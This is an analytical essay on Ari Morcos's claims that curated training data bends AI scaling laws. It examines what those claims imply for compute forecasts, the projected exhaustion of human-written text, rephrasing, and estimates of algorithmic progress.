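# What Ari Morcos's claims about data quality imply for forecasts of AI capabilities and compute

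## Morcos's claim that better data changes scaling laws

Ari Morcos is a machine-learning researcher and the chief executive of DatologyAI, which sells data curation. Curation means filtering, balancing, rewriting, mixing and ordering training data so that a model learns more from it. Morcos earned a doctorate in neurobiology at Harvard in 2016, and worked at DeepMind until 2018 and at Meta until 2023. He founded DatologyAI with Bogdan Gaza and Matthew Leavitt in September 2023. AI Engineer's conference profile, *Ari Morcos*, lists a seed round of $11.65 million and a Series A of $46 million for the company.

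Morcos argues that well-chosen data lets a model reach a given performance with far less computation, and that the curves people use to predict future models are misleading because they leave out data quality. He also makes his living from this claim, and outsiders can check only some of the evidence for it. In Latent Space's podcast interview *Better Data is All You Need* (2025), he explained that his company, DatologyAI, publishes the intuition behind its methods but withholds the details a competitor would need to reproduce them.

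### How a scaling law becomes a forecast

A language model learns by predicting each next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large body of text. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) this takes, which is roughly six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens. Active parameters are the adjustable numbers the model uses for each token. Training a model with eight billion active parameters on a trillion tokens takes about 4.8 × 10²² FLOP.

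A scaling law is a fitted curve that predicts a model's error from its compute, size or amount of data. It is usually a power law, error = A × D^−b, where D is the amount of data. On logarithmic axes this is a straight line, with the coefficient A setting its height and the exponent b its slope. A forecaster trains some small models or collects published results, fits the line, and extends it to a budget nobody has used yet.

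A language model's loss, its prediction error on unseen text, falls slowly as training data grows. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI put the data exponent for language models at 0.095 in 2020. Sorcher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *Beyond neural scaling laws* with an example in which ten times the data lowers the loss only from about 3.4 to 2.8. Liu and Gore (2026) note in *Neural Scaling Universality* that DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study reported an exponent of 0.28, and that a later re-analysis of its experiments found 0.37. These two exponents are not directly comparable with Kaplan's because they describe only the part of the loss above a floor set by the unpredictability of the text itself.

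### The argument from marginal information

The Kaplan and Chinchilla scaling laws describe training on randomly sampled data. Morcos called this assumption "insane" on the Latent Space podcast, since "garbage in, garbage out" is among the oldest sayings in computer science. His example is a training set with 10,000 slightly different summaries of *Hamlet*. Any one of them may be excellent, and a human reviewer would approve it, but a model trained on the first few learns almost nothing from the rest.

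Morcos focuses on marginal information gain, which is how much a model learns from the next data point given what it has already seen. In another interview, Infinite Curiosity Pod's *Algorithmic Data Curation*, he said that the odds of learning something from the next point fall as the dataset grows, at exactly the rate of the scaling law. He attributes the power law to this decay. If a curator could keep the gain flat, so that the millionth example were as informative as the first, the scaling curve would bend and error would drop much faster.

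On the same podcast, Morcos applied this argument to forecasts that some future GPT model will cost $100 billion or a trillion dollars, saying they come from people "naively extrapolating out these curves". He repeated the point on Latent Space in August 2025, using the trillion-dollar figure.

Morcos describes the assumption a little unfairly. With random sampling, the fitted curve gives the average return from drawing more text from one particular pool, so the documents need not be equally useful. A curve that is accurate for that pool can still be wrong for a better one. This criticism is narrower than Morcos's and easier to defend.

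### What Sorcher and colleagues proved in 2022

The mathematics behind the argument comes from a paper by Sorcher and colleagues, on which Morcos was joint senior author while at Meta. The paper won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Its proof concerns perceptrons, the simplest neural networks, which add up weighted inputs and output yes or no. A "teacher" perceptron labels random inputs, and a "student" perceptron tries to learn the teacher's rule from the labelled examples. When the examples are random, the student's error falls in proportion to 1/D, where D is the number of examples. None of the examples are junk and all the labels are correct, so this power law comes purely from redundancy.

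Sorcher and colleagues then prune the data. They briefly train a rough probe student and use it to measure how far each example lies from the boundary between yes and no. Examples closer to the boundary count as harder. They keep the hardest fraction *f* of the pool and train a fresh student on it.

If *f* stays constant while the pool grows, the error at first falls exponentially with the number of examples kept, then goes back to falling as 1/D. A fixed filter therefore speeds up early progress but doesn't change the long-run slope. To escape the power law, the curator has to keep a smaller fraction of the pool as it grows. Intuitively, this is because a better student disagrees with the teacher in an ever narrower strip around the boundary, so a constant fraction of the pool contains more and more examples that the student would already get right.

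The paper expresses this in terms of information gain, I(α) = −dS/dα, where α is the number of examples per parameter and S is the remaining uncertainty about the teacher's weights. Under random sampling, and under any fixed *f*, the gain decays towards zero as a power law. If *f* shrinks at the right pace, the gain levels off at one nat (about 1.44 bits) per example, and the error falls at least exponentially. This exponential fall is measured against only the examples kept. The pool they are drawn from must grow faster than the kept set, so pruning reduces training compute but not the amount of data that must be collected.

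Keeping the hard examples works better when data is plentiful, while keeping the easy ones works better when it is scarce, because a student model with little data has not yet learned the basics and overfits to hard cases. Sorscher and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network, on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset.

All this assumes the probe ranks the examples correctly. If its weights point 10 degrees away from the teacher's, keeping less than 24 percent of a large pool brings no further improvement. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46 percent. Past that limit the power law returns, so the exponential regime lasts only as long as the scoring method ranks examples accurately enough.

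The image experiments partly confirmed the theory. Error fell faster than a power law on CIFAR-10, on the house-number dataset SVHN and on ImageNet, a collection of about a million labelled photographs. A vision model already trained on a larger set of images did as well after fine-tuning on 10 percent of CIFAR-10 as after fine-tuning on all of it. Another network, trained first on half of ImageNet, did as well on CIFAR-10 as one trained first on all of ImageNet.

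The scoring methods worked less well on ImageNet, where Sorscher and colleagues compared ten of them and found that most did poorly. The few that matched training on the full dataset needed about 80 percent of it. The best existing method, which estimates how much a network must memorise each image, took an extremely large amount of compute. The team developed an alternative that needs much less. It sorts images into clusters without using labels and treats those far from a cluster's centre as hard. It performed about as well as the best existing method when at least 70 to 80 percent of the data was kept. Every method also made the classes more unbalanced, which the researchers had to correct by hand.

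Discarding a fifth of the images without losing accuracy gives a compute multiplier of about 1.25, where the multiplier is the factor by which an improvement cuts the compute needed for the same performance. This gain is useful but far from exponential, though ImageNet's makers had already weeded out many uninformative pictures. Morcos acknowledges the result's limits. He told Latent Space that the proof holds for perceptrons, that the paper's metrics got "one step there", and that DatologyAI exists to close the gap.

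### What later theory did to the result

Later work has mostly narrowed the conditions under which pruning can beat the power law. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that methods which score each example and drop the low scorers stop working well once 30 percent or less of the data remains. Beating the power law requires pruning that heavily, so the paper concludes that these methods cannot do it.

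In *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025) generalised the setting of Sorcher and colleagues (2022) to training labels that may be wrong. They varied the amount of data and the quality of the labels, and asked what share of a given pool yields the lowest error when the curator favours hard examples. Keeping the whole pool was best in three of the four combinations. A small selection of hard examples was best only where data was abundant and the labels came from a strong source. In the other three cases, discarding easy examples would not improve the model. Some form of pruning might still save compute in those cases, since this paper holds the pool fixed while Sorcher and colleagues hold the size of the training set fixed.

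Dohmatob and colleagues use this to reconcile some odd results from language models on AIME, a mathematics competition. Fine-tuning on 1,000 problems selected from a pool of 59,000 gave a score of 56.7 percent, against 53.3 percent for the whole pool. But on the hardest questions, larger sets mostly did better. Scores were 28.4 percent with 1,000 examples, 52.1 percent with 10,000 and 64.9 percent with a million, using sets from several different sources. They attribute the difference to the base model already being strong on most of the test and weak on the hard part. These results concern a short stage after the main training run, whereas the laws that forecasters extrapolate describe the main run.

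### A shifted curve or a steeper one

Better data can change a scaling law in two ways. It can lower the whole line without changing its slope, as if each token counted for several, or it can raise the exponent, which makes the line steeper. Morcos's phrase "bending the scaling law" properly describes the second, but a company that reports a tenfold saving at one model size may have observed either.

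Take a law in which error falls as D^−0.1. Halving the error then takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the data. If curation makes every token worth ten, the requirement drops to about 102 times. If instead curation raises the exponent to 0.2, starting from the same point, it drops to 32 times. The gap widens with ambition:

| Target error, relative to the start | Exponent 0.1 | Exponent 0.1, tenfold shift | Exponent 0.2 |
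|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 1,024 × data | about 102 × | 32 × |
| One quarter | about 1.05 million × | about 105,000 × | 1,024 × |
| One eighth | about 1.07 billion × | about 107 million × | 32,768 × |

After a shift in the curve, each further halving still takes 1,024 times as much data, so a forecaster can account for the shift by applying a constant multiplier once. If a naive curve implies that some future model will cost a trillion dollars, and cost is proportional to compute, a tenfold shift lowers that to $100 billion, but the next step up still requires the same proportional increase in spending. With a higher exponent, the saving grows with scale, so a correction that fits today's models would be far too small for future ones.

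For language models, most of the evidence points to a shift in the scaling line without a change in its slope. In *Scaling Laws Revisited*, Subramanyam and Chen (2025) added a data-quality term to the Chinchilla formula and tested it by injecting different levels of noise into training text. Loss changed predictably with quality, and they describe the effect as a change in the effective amount of data. If noise reduces that amount by the same fraction at every scale, for example from a million tokens to 600,000, the line shifts but keeps its slope. However, injected noise is a crude approximation of the differences between real web pages, and removing it is a small part of what DatologyAI sells.

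Liu and Gore go further and argue that data quality can barely change the exponents. In their account, the exponents come from general features of how these networks learn, mainly softmax, the function that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities for the next token. When the right answer is nearly certain, softmax weakens the learning signal so that the loss above the floor falls as D^−1/3, whatever the text. Halving that part of the loss then always takes eight times as much data. Better data lowers the coefficient instead, and halving the coefficient has the same effect as using eight times as much data. Liu and Gore find that three families of models fit this pattern, but they call their account a hypothesis that needs more verification. Their main fits fix the exponents in advance, although they report that fits with free exponents also work well.

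Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They derive the data exponent from two measurable properties of a text. β describes how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens with distance, and γ describes how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict as the model sees more of the preceding text. With more data, a model can detect weaker links and use a longer context. That length grows as D^(1/2β), so the loss above the floor falls as D^(−γ/2β).

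The formula matched the results of small models that the team trained on simple children's stories (γ = 0.325) and Wikipedia articles (γ = 0.265). If exponents depend on the text, a curator who changes the text could change the exponent, for better or worse. But Cagnetta and colleagues did not test curation, and their formula describes the loss on text of the same kind as the training data, so a collection that is easier to learn by this measure won't necessarily produce a more capable model.

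The disagreement is hard to settle by fitting curves. The two published exponents for Chinchilla, 0.28 and 0.37, come from the same set of experiments, yet they imply that halving the data-dependent part of the loss takes about 12 times and 6.5 times the data, respectively. Any effect of curation on the exponent would have to be large to be distinguishable from that difference.

The size of a shift may also vary with the compute budget. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) reports that the right strictness for a filter depends on that budget, and that earlier methods set it without considering how long the model would train. A filter tuned on small runs may therefore help more or less on a large one. This fits the perceptron result, in which the right fraction of data to keep depended on the size of the pool.

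### The line through Trinity Large

In a 2026 conference talk, summarised in AI Engineer's *Data Quality is the Compute Multiplier* (2026), Morcos plotted benchmark error against training compute for two small models trained on DatologyAI's data. Extending a straight line through these two points takes it approximately through the point for Trinity Large, a model that Arcee AI trained with roughly 50 times the compute. He recommends testing a data recipe with 50 to 100 times less compute before committing to the large run, provided the small runs imitate the large run's scarcity of tokens.

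*ÜberWeb* (Carranza, Mentzer et al., 2026), a DatologyAI paper that lists Morcos among its contributors, describes three models. The two small ones have 3 billion and 8 billion parameters and were each trained on a trillion tokens. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active for any one token, and was trained on 17 trillion tokens. All three used data from the same curated corpus, and the small models followed Trinity's three-phase schedule, in which the share of non-English text rises from 5 to 10 to 20 percent.

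The fit is weak evidence because any two points define a line, so only the third tests it. The two small models are also less than a factor of three apart in compute, and the line extends another factor of about 28 to reach Trinity. Over that distance, a 2 percent error in measuring the 8-billion-parameter model moves the prediction for Trinity by about 9 percent. Both small models were trained on the same number of tokens, so the line between them reflects the effect of model size, while Trinity differs from them mainly in having been trained on 17 times more text. The fit is therefore little help in judging how error falls with more data, which is the subject of the argument about marginal information.

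The plot also has no matching line for models trained on ordinary data. *ÜberWeb* compares its small models with other developers' systems and reports equal or better multilingual results with four to ten times less compute, but those systems differ in many ways besides their data. Its controlled comparisons with text that DatologyAI had not curated all use 3 billion parameters and 60 billion tokens, so they can't show whether better data shifts the scaling curve or makes it steeper. Morcos is somewhat ambiguous about this in his talk too. He illustrates better data with a learning curve that simply moves upward, and later credits the 2022 paper with changing the exponent.

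Still, the Trinity result is some evidence in favour of extrapolation. With the data recipe held fixed, a crude line through the results of two small models came close to the result of a much larger one with a different architecture. That would be surprising luck if scaling laws were generally unreliable. The sensible inference for forecasters is that a scaling law is specific to the data recipe behind it, which goes a step beyond Morcos's advice to people planning training runs. A line from a developer's older models may be a poor guide to a new model trained on better data, so forecasters may learn much more from small runs on the new data. Finding out whether the slope also changes would require training matched series of models on curated and ordinary text, at several sizes and amounts of data, and comparing the two exponents.

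## Whether better data removes the limit on training text

In the perceptron proof, a curator escapes the power law only while the pool of raw examples grows faster than the set kept from it. Human writing grows too slowly for that. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, estimates that the text on the web grows by at most 10 percent a year, while the datasets used to train language models had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. It projects that developers will have used all the suitable public text between 2026 and 2032 (an 80 percent interval). Beyond this point, called the data wall, developers cannot scale further by adding more human-written text.

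If models learn much more from good data than from the same amount of ordinary data, as Morcos argues, developers should reach the limit on training text later. But filtering, the most familiar kind of curation, removes text and so leaves less to train on.

### How Epoch AI dates the data wall

The estimate starts from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about four bytes. After allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, Villalobos and colleagues get a median of 510 trillion tokens.

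They then judge from experiments on filtering that developers can use between 10 and 40 percent of deduplicated web text without losing much performance. Because a model can learn from the same text more than once, they multiply what is left by two to five. The result is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The geometric midpoints of the two ranges give a similar figure, since 510 × 0.2 × 3.2 is about 326. With those midpoints, the 300 trillion would be about 100 trillion distinct tokens, each used about three times.

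Epoch AI's forecast already assumes careful filtering and several passes over the data, so multiplying its 300 trillion tokens by DatologyAI's gains would count part of those gains twice. Better curation has already moved the projected date once. In 2022, Epoch AI forecast that high-quality text would run out by 2024, and its revised forecast put the median at 2028. Between the two forecasts, researchers found that well-filtered web pages can train better models than hand-picked collections of books and papers, which raised the estimate of usable text fivefold. They also found that some repetition does little harm.

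Villalobos and colleagues estimate demand by averaging two projections. One starts from about 10 trillion tokens and extends the historical growth of 2.4 times a year. The other calculates demand from compute, using the Chinchilla study's recommendation of about 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, a training run of C FLOP calls for √(20C/6) tokens, so a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP calls for about 400 trillion, roughly the whole stock.

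Many developers use more text than this rule prescribes, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. Overtraining by a factor of k means using k times as many tokens per parameter, which takes √k times as much text for the same compute. Fivefold overtraining brings the date forward to 2027, and hundredfold overtraining to 2025. Meta overtrained its Llama 3 70B about tenfold. Developers can instead train ever larger models on a fixed dataset. Villalobos and colleagues think this could add the equivalent of up to a hundredfold increase in compute before the gains level off, so progress would slow gradually rather than stop when the text runs out.

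A more recent estimate, from Epoch AI's list of language models since 2010, is that training datasets grow 3.7 times a year, but the list's latest entries fit the slower rate better. Llama 3 used 15 trillion tokens in April 2024, and Alibaba's Qwen3 used 36 trillion a year later, a 2.4-fold increase. Moonshot's Kimi K2 used only 16 trillion in July 2025, and Trinity Large used 17 trillion in 2026. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is listed at 150 trillion, but that is close to its compute divided by six times its active parameters, so it is probably an estimate of tokens processed and not a count of distinct text. Starting from Qwen3's 36 trillion, datasets would reach 300 trillion tokens in autumn 2027 if they grew 2.4 times a year, and around the end of 2026 if they grew 3.7 times. The developers of the strongest models mostly keep their dataset sizes secret, so their datasets could be closer to the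 limit than these figures suggest.

### Throwing text away

DatologyAI combined three open web datasets totalling about 25 trillion tokens and produced about 7 trillion from them for AFM-4.5B, a small model that Arcee AI released in July 2025. Arcee AI's *Announcing the Official Launch of AFM-4.5B* gives slightly different figures, with 6.5 trillion tokens of general data followed by 1.5 trillion with an emphasis on mathematics and code. Morcos told Latent Space that the model was consistently beating Google's comparable Gemma model before it had trained on a trillion tokens.

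Curation saves compute, but whether it saves text depends on how much the filter discards. If a curator keeps a fraction f of the pool, and training on each kept token improves the model as much as training on m ordinary ones, the pool's training value is multiplied by f × m. Reducing 25 trillion tokens to 7 trillion keeps 28 percent, so each kept token must be worth more than about 3.6 ordinary ones for curation to increase the pool's value. If each is worth ten, the value rises 2.8-fold. This distinction is an inference from Morcos's figures, since he states his gains in training tokens and compute, not in the amount of distinct text consumed.

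The AFM-4.5B figures are only a rough guide to f. The three datasets overlap, so some of the discarded text was duplicated, and removing it lost no information. Morcos also said that DatologyAI could get up to 15 trillion tokens of nearly the same quality from the same pool. But the 7 trillion tokens include text that DatologyAI had rewritten, so less than 28 percent of the original text survived.

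Villalobos and colleagues expected data selection to do little to ease the limit on training text. They cite one study in which pruning helped less than tripling the dataset, and another in which it helped about as much as adding 20 percent more data. Morcos claims far larger gains, but from many techniques combined. In his 2026 talk for AI Engineer, he acknowledged that a filtered and balanced dataset is "typically still too small". His remedies are to show the model good text more than once and to rewrite it.

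### How often a model can reuse good text

Morcos told Latent Space that repeating high-quality tokens is almost always better than adding new ones of lower quality. Pratyush Maini, later one of DatologyAI's first employees, co-authored a paper, *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, that found a limit to this in an experiment with vision models. The researchers trained the models on a pool of 128 million captioned images, either unfiltered or cut to the best 10 percent. After 128 million training samples, the model trained on the filtered pool scored 7.5 percentage points higher. Beyond about 450 million samples, when that model had seen each image more than 30 times, the model trained on the unfiltered pool did better.

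They explain this with a half-life. The exponent that measures a pool's usefulness starts at b on the first reading and falls to b × (½)^(k/τ) after k further passes. More diverse pools have a larger τ, so a narrow selection of excellent examples loses its usefulness sooner than a broad one. Language models seem to reach the limit earlier than these vision models did. The same paper cites a 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues, in which repetition beyond four passes added almost nothing compared with new text.

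More recent work suggests that the limit depends partly on how developers train their models. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) notes that earlier studies of scarce data hadn't tuned regularisation, the penalties that discourage a model from memorising its training set. It also gets more from limited text by averaging the predictions of several models and by training one model to imitate others. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) finds that using smaller batches of examples for each update can help when the data repeats. It also cites a 2025 result that directly supports Morcos. Fang and colleagues found that, with well-tuned regularisation, repeated training on filtered text can beat training on the unfiltered set, which was ten times larger.

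Filtering reduces the compute needed for training by discarding text, while repeated passes and multiple models use more compute to reduce the amount of text needed. A developer that has reached the limit on training text can't get the full savings in both text and compute.

The conflict is sharpest for large, heavily overtrained models. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, the largest training run it knows of, used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If all of that compute went on text, the run would need about 41 trillion tokens under the Chinchilla rule, 129 trillion with tenfold overtraining and 408 trillion with hundredfold overtraining. With 100 trillion distinct tokens of good text, hundredfold overtraining would need only about four passes over the data. If a stricter filter kept a tenth of that text, tenfold overtraining would need about 13 passes and hundredfold about 41.

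A large model may also benefit less from strict filtering. A small model has little capacity, so mediocre text can crowd out better text, while a large model can still learn from a lot of mediocre text. It is unclear how much this matters for frontier models, because the experiments on both sides used far smaller ones.

### Rephrasing

Rephrasing means using a model to rewrite existing documents in new formats, so that the information comes from the document and not from the model. In Morcos's example, one of hundreds of templates turns an article about a corporate takeover into a series of true-or-false questions. *BeyondWeb* (Maini, Dorna and colleagues, 2025), a DatologyAI paper that lists Morcos among its leaders, describes the company's system. The system turns a high-quality selection of web pages into question-and-answer pairs, texts with a teaching tone and denser versions of the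 originals.

The team trained models on BeyondWeb and on competing datasets, then averaged each model's scores on 14 benchmarks. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 180 billion tokens scored 63.7 percent when the data was BeyondWeb, 61.1 percent when it was Nvidia's rephrased data and 56.6 percent when it was RedPajama, a lightly curated web collection. The BeyondWeb model matched RedPajama's final score after 23.2 billion tokens, 7.7 times fewer. RedPajama text was not scarce in this experiment, so the comparison shows that models learn faster from BeyondWeb but doesn't test whether better data removes the limit on training text.

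For that, the team trained models with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens each and limited how much of the text was original:

| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| 20 billion tokens of web text, seen once | 46.2% |
| 10 billion tokens of web text, seen twice | 45.5% |
| 10 billion of web text, 10 billion of machine-written continuations | 46.2% |
| 10 billion of web text, plus the same text rephrased | 49.2% |
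| BeyondWeb | 50.4% |

Morcos says that rephrasing breaks the data wall because the resulting model beats one trained on all the raw text. The fourth row is the clearest evidence, since it adds no new source documents and still scores three points higher than training on twice as much real text. But the shortage of text had little effect in this test. Repeating the text instead of using fresh text lowered the score by only 0.7 points, so most of the gain must come from the rewritten text being easier to learn from or closer to what the benchmarks test. The experiment doesn't show what happens when a developer has already rewritten all its good text many times.

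Resemblance to the tests probably explains only part of the gain. When the team raised the share of natural conversational text from under 4 percent to 50 percent, scores rose by just 0.9 points. The rephrasing model, which was trained on far more than 10 billion tokens, may also add knowledge from that training. The team raises this concern about the continuations, and it applies to rephrasing too. However, the rephraser's ability mattered little. Data from four models gave results within a point of each other, and the model with the lowest benchmark score produced the best data.

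This also matters for model collapse, in which models trained on other models' output gradually lose the rarer parts of human writing. Morcos thinks the danger comes mainly from asking a model to invent text from what it knows. A model that rephrases existing documents only has to transform them accurately, so a weak one can produce training data for a much stronger one. This is plausible, though rephrasing can still drop unusual details or make the style more uniform, and Morcos concedes that synthetic data always has some bias.

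By the same argument, if all the information comes from the original documents, rephrasing them cannot add facts that nobody wrote down. Rephrasing is better understood as a more effective kind of repetition, which would raise Epoch AI's factor of two to five by some unknown amount. *BeyondWeb* lists the hidden repetition in synthetic text as an open problem. Encouragingly, when the team trained a one-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, about 50 times the Chinchilla amount, its lead over the RedPajama model kept growing, while models trained on the other synthetic datasets began to overfit.

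DatologyAI now relies on rephrasing at scale. A later dataset it built for Arcee contains 20 trillion tokens, more than 8 trillion of them synthetic.

### How much time a gain in data efficiency buys

Suppose that a new method cuts the distinct text needed for a given performance by a factor of M, and that demand for text otherwise grows g-fold each year. The method then delays the wall by log M / log g years. At a round growth rate of 2.5, a tenfold gain buys about 2.5 years and a hundredfold gain about five, which would move Epoch AI's median from 2028 to roughly 2030 or 2033. The delay depends on the growth rate:

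| Yearly growth in demand for text | Tenfold gain | Hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2.24 × (square root of Epoch AI's fivefold growth in compute) | 2.9 years | 5.7 years |
| 2.4 × (Villalobos and colleagues) | 2.6 years | 5.3 years |
| 3.7 × (Epoch AI's list of models) | 1.8 years | 3.5 years |

These figures rest on the assumptions that the gain comes on top of the filtering and repetition already in the estimate, that it holds for the largest models, and that demand keeps growing at the same pace. M also has to be a saving in distinct text, so discarding text reduces it. If curation makes each remaining token worth ten uncurated ones but discards 72 percent of the pool, as it did for AFM-4.5B, M is 2.8 and the delay shrinks to a little over a year.

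A recurring gain in data efficiency delays the limit far longer than a single gain. Demand that starts at 36 trillion tokens and grows 2.5-fold a year reaches 300 trillion in 2.3 years. If data efficiency doubled every year, net demand would grow only 1.25-fold a year and take about nine and a half years to reach that level. Villalobos and colleagues thought such improvements might keep pace with demand, and they expected developers to find a way past the limit.

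### Progress that needs less text

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) makes a stronger version of this argument for a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly improve their own software. It argues that software progress just means getting the same capabilities from less compute and less data, and that researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment. A forecast that extrapolates software progress therefore doesn't need to assume a growing supply of text.

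But Forethought also says it is unclear how much more efficiently language models now learn from data, and that much of the measured progress may come from better data. Filtering and rewriting raise the average quality of a dataset towards the best that people have produced. To go beyond that, AI systems would have to create better material themselves, which Forethought expects to be possible but harder. DatologyAI's methods mostly improve data within that limit, so their past gains are weak evidence of what gains are possible beyond it.

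Reinforcement learning, which developers already use, depends much less on text. A model attempts tasks and learns from checks on the results, so it generates much of its own training material. Forethought believes that the shortage of good web text was already reducing the returns to pretraining (the main training run on text) in 2025, but that reinforcement learning and other new techniques kept up the overall pace of progress. A forecast that assumes progress will stop when the text runs out is therefore out of date.

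Text still matters for reinforcement learning, which starts from a pretrained model. Morcos argues that better pretraining data makes the later training more effective. In his AI Engineer talk, he described a legal model for Thomson Reuters. The company's later training improved the model almost three times as much when DatologyAI had first trained it on a better mix of legal and general text.

It also works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Forethought finds that what models learn this way still transfers poorly to other tasks. Covering more of the economy requires many more practice tasks, and the experts needed to build them are scarce. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds these tasks for leading AI developers, says that rushing the work will "just produce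 slop".

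## How large the gains are and whether forecasts already count them

DatologyAI's main compute multipliers run from about 3 to about 150. Much of that range comes from the choice of baseline.

| Date | Multiplier | Compared with | Measured on |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 7.7 | The same model trained on RedPajama | 15 language benchmarks |
| November 2024 | 3.4 | The same model trained on DCLM | 15 language benchmarks |
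| August 2025 | about 12 | Training on DCLM | about 15 language benchmarks |
| 2026 | about 8 | Alibaba's Qwen3 | Multilingual questions |
| 2026 | 145 | Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B | 20 vision-language benchmarks |

The two figures from 2024 come from controlled experiments. In DatologyAI's *Technical Deep-Dive*, the company trained models with 2.7 billion parameters on 180 billion tokens each and changed nothing but the data. It made its own dataset from RedPajama, after removing exact duplicates. The model trained on that dataset averaged 60.5 percent, against 52.0 percent for RedPajama and 56.1 percent for DCLM, a public dataset that keeps roughly the best tenth of a large web collection. It reached RedPajama's final score after about 24 billion tokens and DCLM's after about 54 billion. The same curated data is therefore worth 7.7 times or 3.4 times, depending on the rival. (The later BeyondWeb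 experiment also arrived at 7.7 against RedPajama, but with a larger model.)

Nine months later, Morcos told Latent Space that the company could match DCLM about 12 times faster. He didn't give the model size or the training budget. If the two DCLM figures are comparable, the company's lead over DCLM grew 3.5-fold in nine months, or more than fivefold a year. A young company can improve that quickly by catching up with methods that larger laboratories already use, so this is weak evidence about the pace of improvement at the frontier.

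These ratios cover only the final training run and exclude the compute used to make the data. Suppose curation lets a model with 3 billion parameters train on one trillion tokens instead of ten trillion. Training compute falls from 1.8 × 10²³ to 1.8 × 10²² FLOP. If another model of the same size writes all of those tokens, at about two operations per parameter per token, that adds 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and cuts the multiplier from 10 to 7.5. The overhead matters less when many models share a dataset, or when the trained model is much larger than the one that writes the data.

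The comparison with Qwen3 is less controlled because the models come from different developers. In his 2026 talk for AI Engineer, Morcos reported slightly better multilingual scores with roughly one-eighth of the compute, although only 8 percent of the training tokens were multilingual. Many developers also overtrain their small models, which makes a rival model that stops training earlier look efficient.

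### What the 145-fold figure counts

The largest multiplier comes from a DatologyAI paper on models that answer questions about images, *20/20 Vision Language Models* (Joshi, Yin and colleagues, 2026). The team combined an existing language model, Qwen3-4B, with an existing vision encoder and trained the result on 25 billion tokens of images and text. By the paper's accounting, this took 6.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Qwen3.5-4B was trained on 4 trillion such tokens, which took 9.6 × 10²² FLOP, or 145 times as much compute.

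Both figures leave out the compute used to train the underlying language model on text. The paper lists that model as Qwen3-4B in both cases. If it was trained on all 36 trillion tokens that Alibaba used for Qwen3, that training took about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Adding this to both figures reduces the ratio from 145 to about 1.1. The paper states the exclusion openly, and it is reasonable for judging the one stage of training that the team changed. But the ratio of 145 does not measure how much better data reduces the compute needed to build such a model from scratch.

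The curated model also scored slightly lower than Qwen3.5-4B on the 20 public benchmarks, averaging 68.7 percent against 70.8 percent, though it led by 59.9 to 52.4 on DatologyAI's own test suite. Choosing Qwen3.5-4B as the comparison makes the gain look larger. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-4B did better than Qwen3.5-4B on both sets of tests with less training, and the ratio against that model is 85. The ratio is 15 against InternVL3.5-4B, which the curated model beat on both sets.

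The controlled part of the paper is more informative. With the same architecture, training recipe and number of tokens, the model trained on uncurated data scored 54.7 percent, 14 points less than the one trained on curated data. Four tests of locating things in pictures account for about two-thirds of that gain, and the average gain on the other 16 tests is about six points. The gain was also larger on benchmarks whose formats had informed the curation. In models half the size, scores rose by 15.4 points on those 11 benchmarks and by 7.2 points on the other nine. The smallest curated model outscored the largest uncurated one, which used 4.4 times as much compute, so within this experiment the multiplier is at least 4.4.

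### Private data and another hundredfold

Frontier laboratories don't train on RedPajama or DCLM. Morcos told Latent Space that most of them have put most of their data work into building better private versions of Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages behind both datasets, and that they have strong reasons not to share them. A dataset worth 12 times DCLM would offer a threefold gain to a laboratory whose private data is already worth four times DCLM, and no gain to one whose data is already worth 12 times DCLM. Outsiders can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

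Morcos has two reasons to expect a gain anyway. He says that data teams at the large laboratories, including those he saw at Meta and DeepMind, get too few resources given the improvements they deliver. He also says that new curation adds to the gains from earlier curation. His evidence is that DCLM and FineWeb, another public dataset, both improved a lot when DatologyAI curated them, and DCLM kept its lead. However, DatologyAI found in 2024 that most simple rule-based filters had little effect on RedPajama because its makers had already curated it.

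On the same podcast, Morcos said that his company, DatologyAI, had already achieved tenfold gains and that he thought there was "at least another 100x" to come. He said this because the company knew of many useful steps it wasn't yet taking, and its filtering and synthetic data were still far from optimal. He gave no calculation, baseline or date. Taken literally, the two gains together would make training a thousand times more efficient than on ordinary public data. The 100x figure is an informed guess from someone who has run many data experiments and who sells the product.

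### How forecasters measure algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed for a given capability. Forecasters multiply training compute by the accumulated efficiency gains to get effective compute. If efficiency triples in a year while training compute grows fivefold, effective compute grows 15-fold.

Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, reviewed the estimates in February 2026 for its Gradient Updates newsletter. One common method is to pick a level of capability and measure how fast the compute needed to reach it has fallen over the years. Another is to fit a statistical model that relates compute, capability and release date. In a simple example Ho gives, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. Given how scores rise with compute among OpenAI's other models,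 this improvement implies efficiency gains of two to five times a year.

The newer model had both a better architecture and better data, and neither method separates their effects. The estimate counts the whole improvement as "algorithms", so the trend already includes any curation that leading developers have done since GPT-3. Ho prefers the term "software progress" for this reason.

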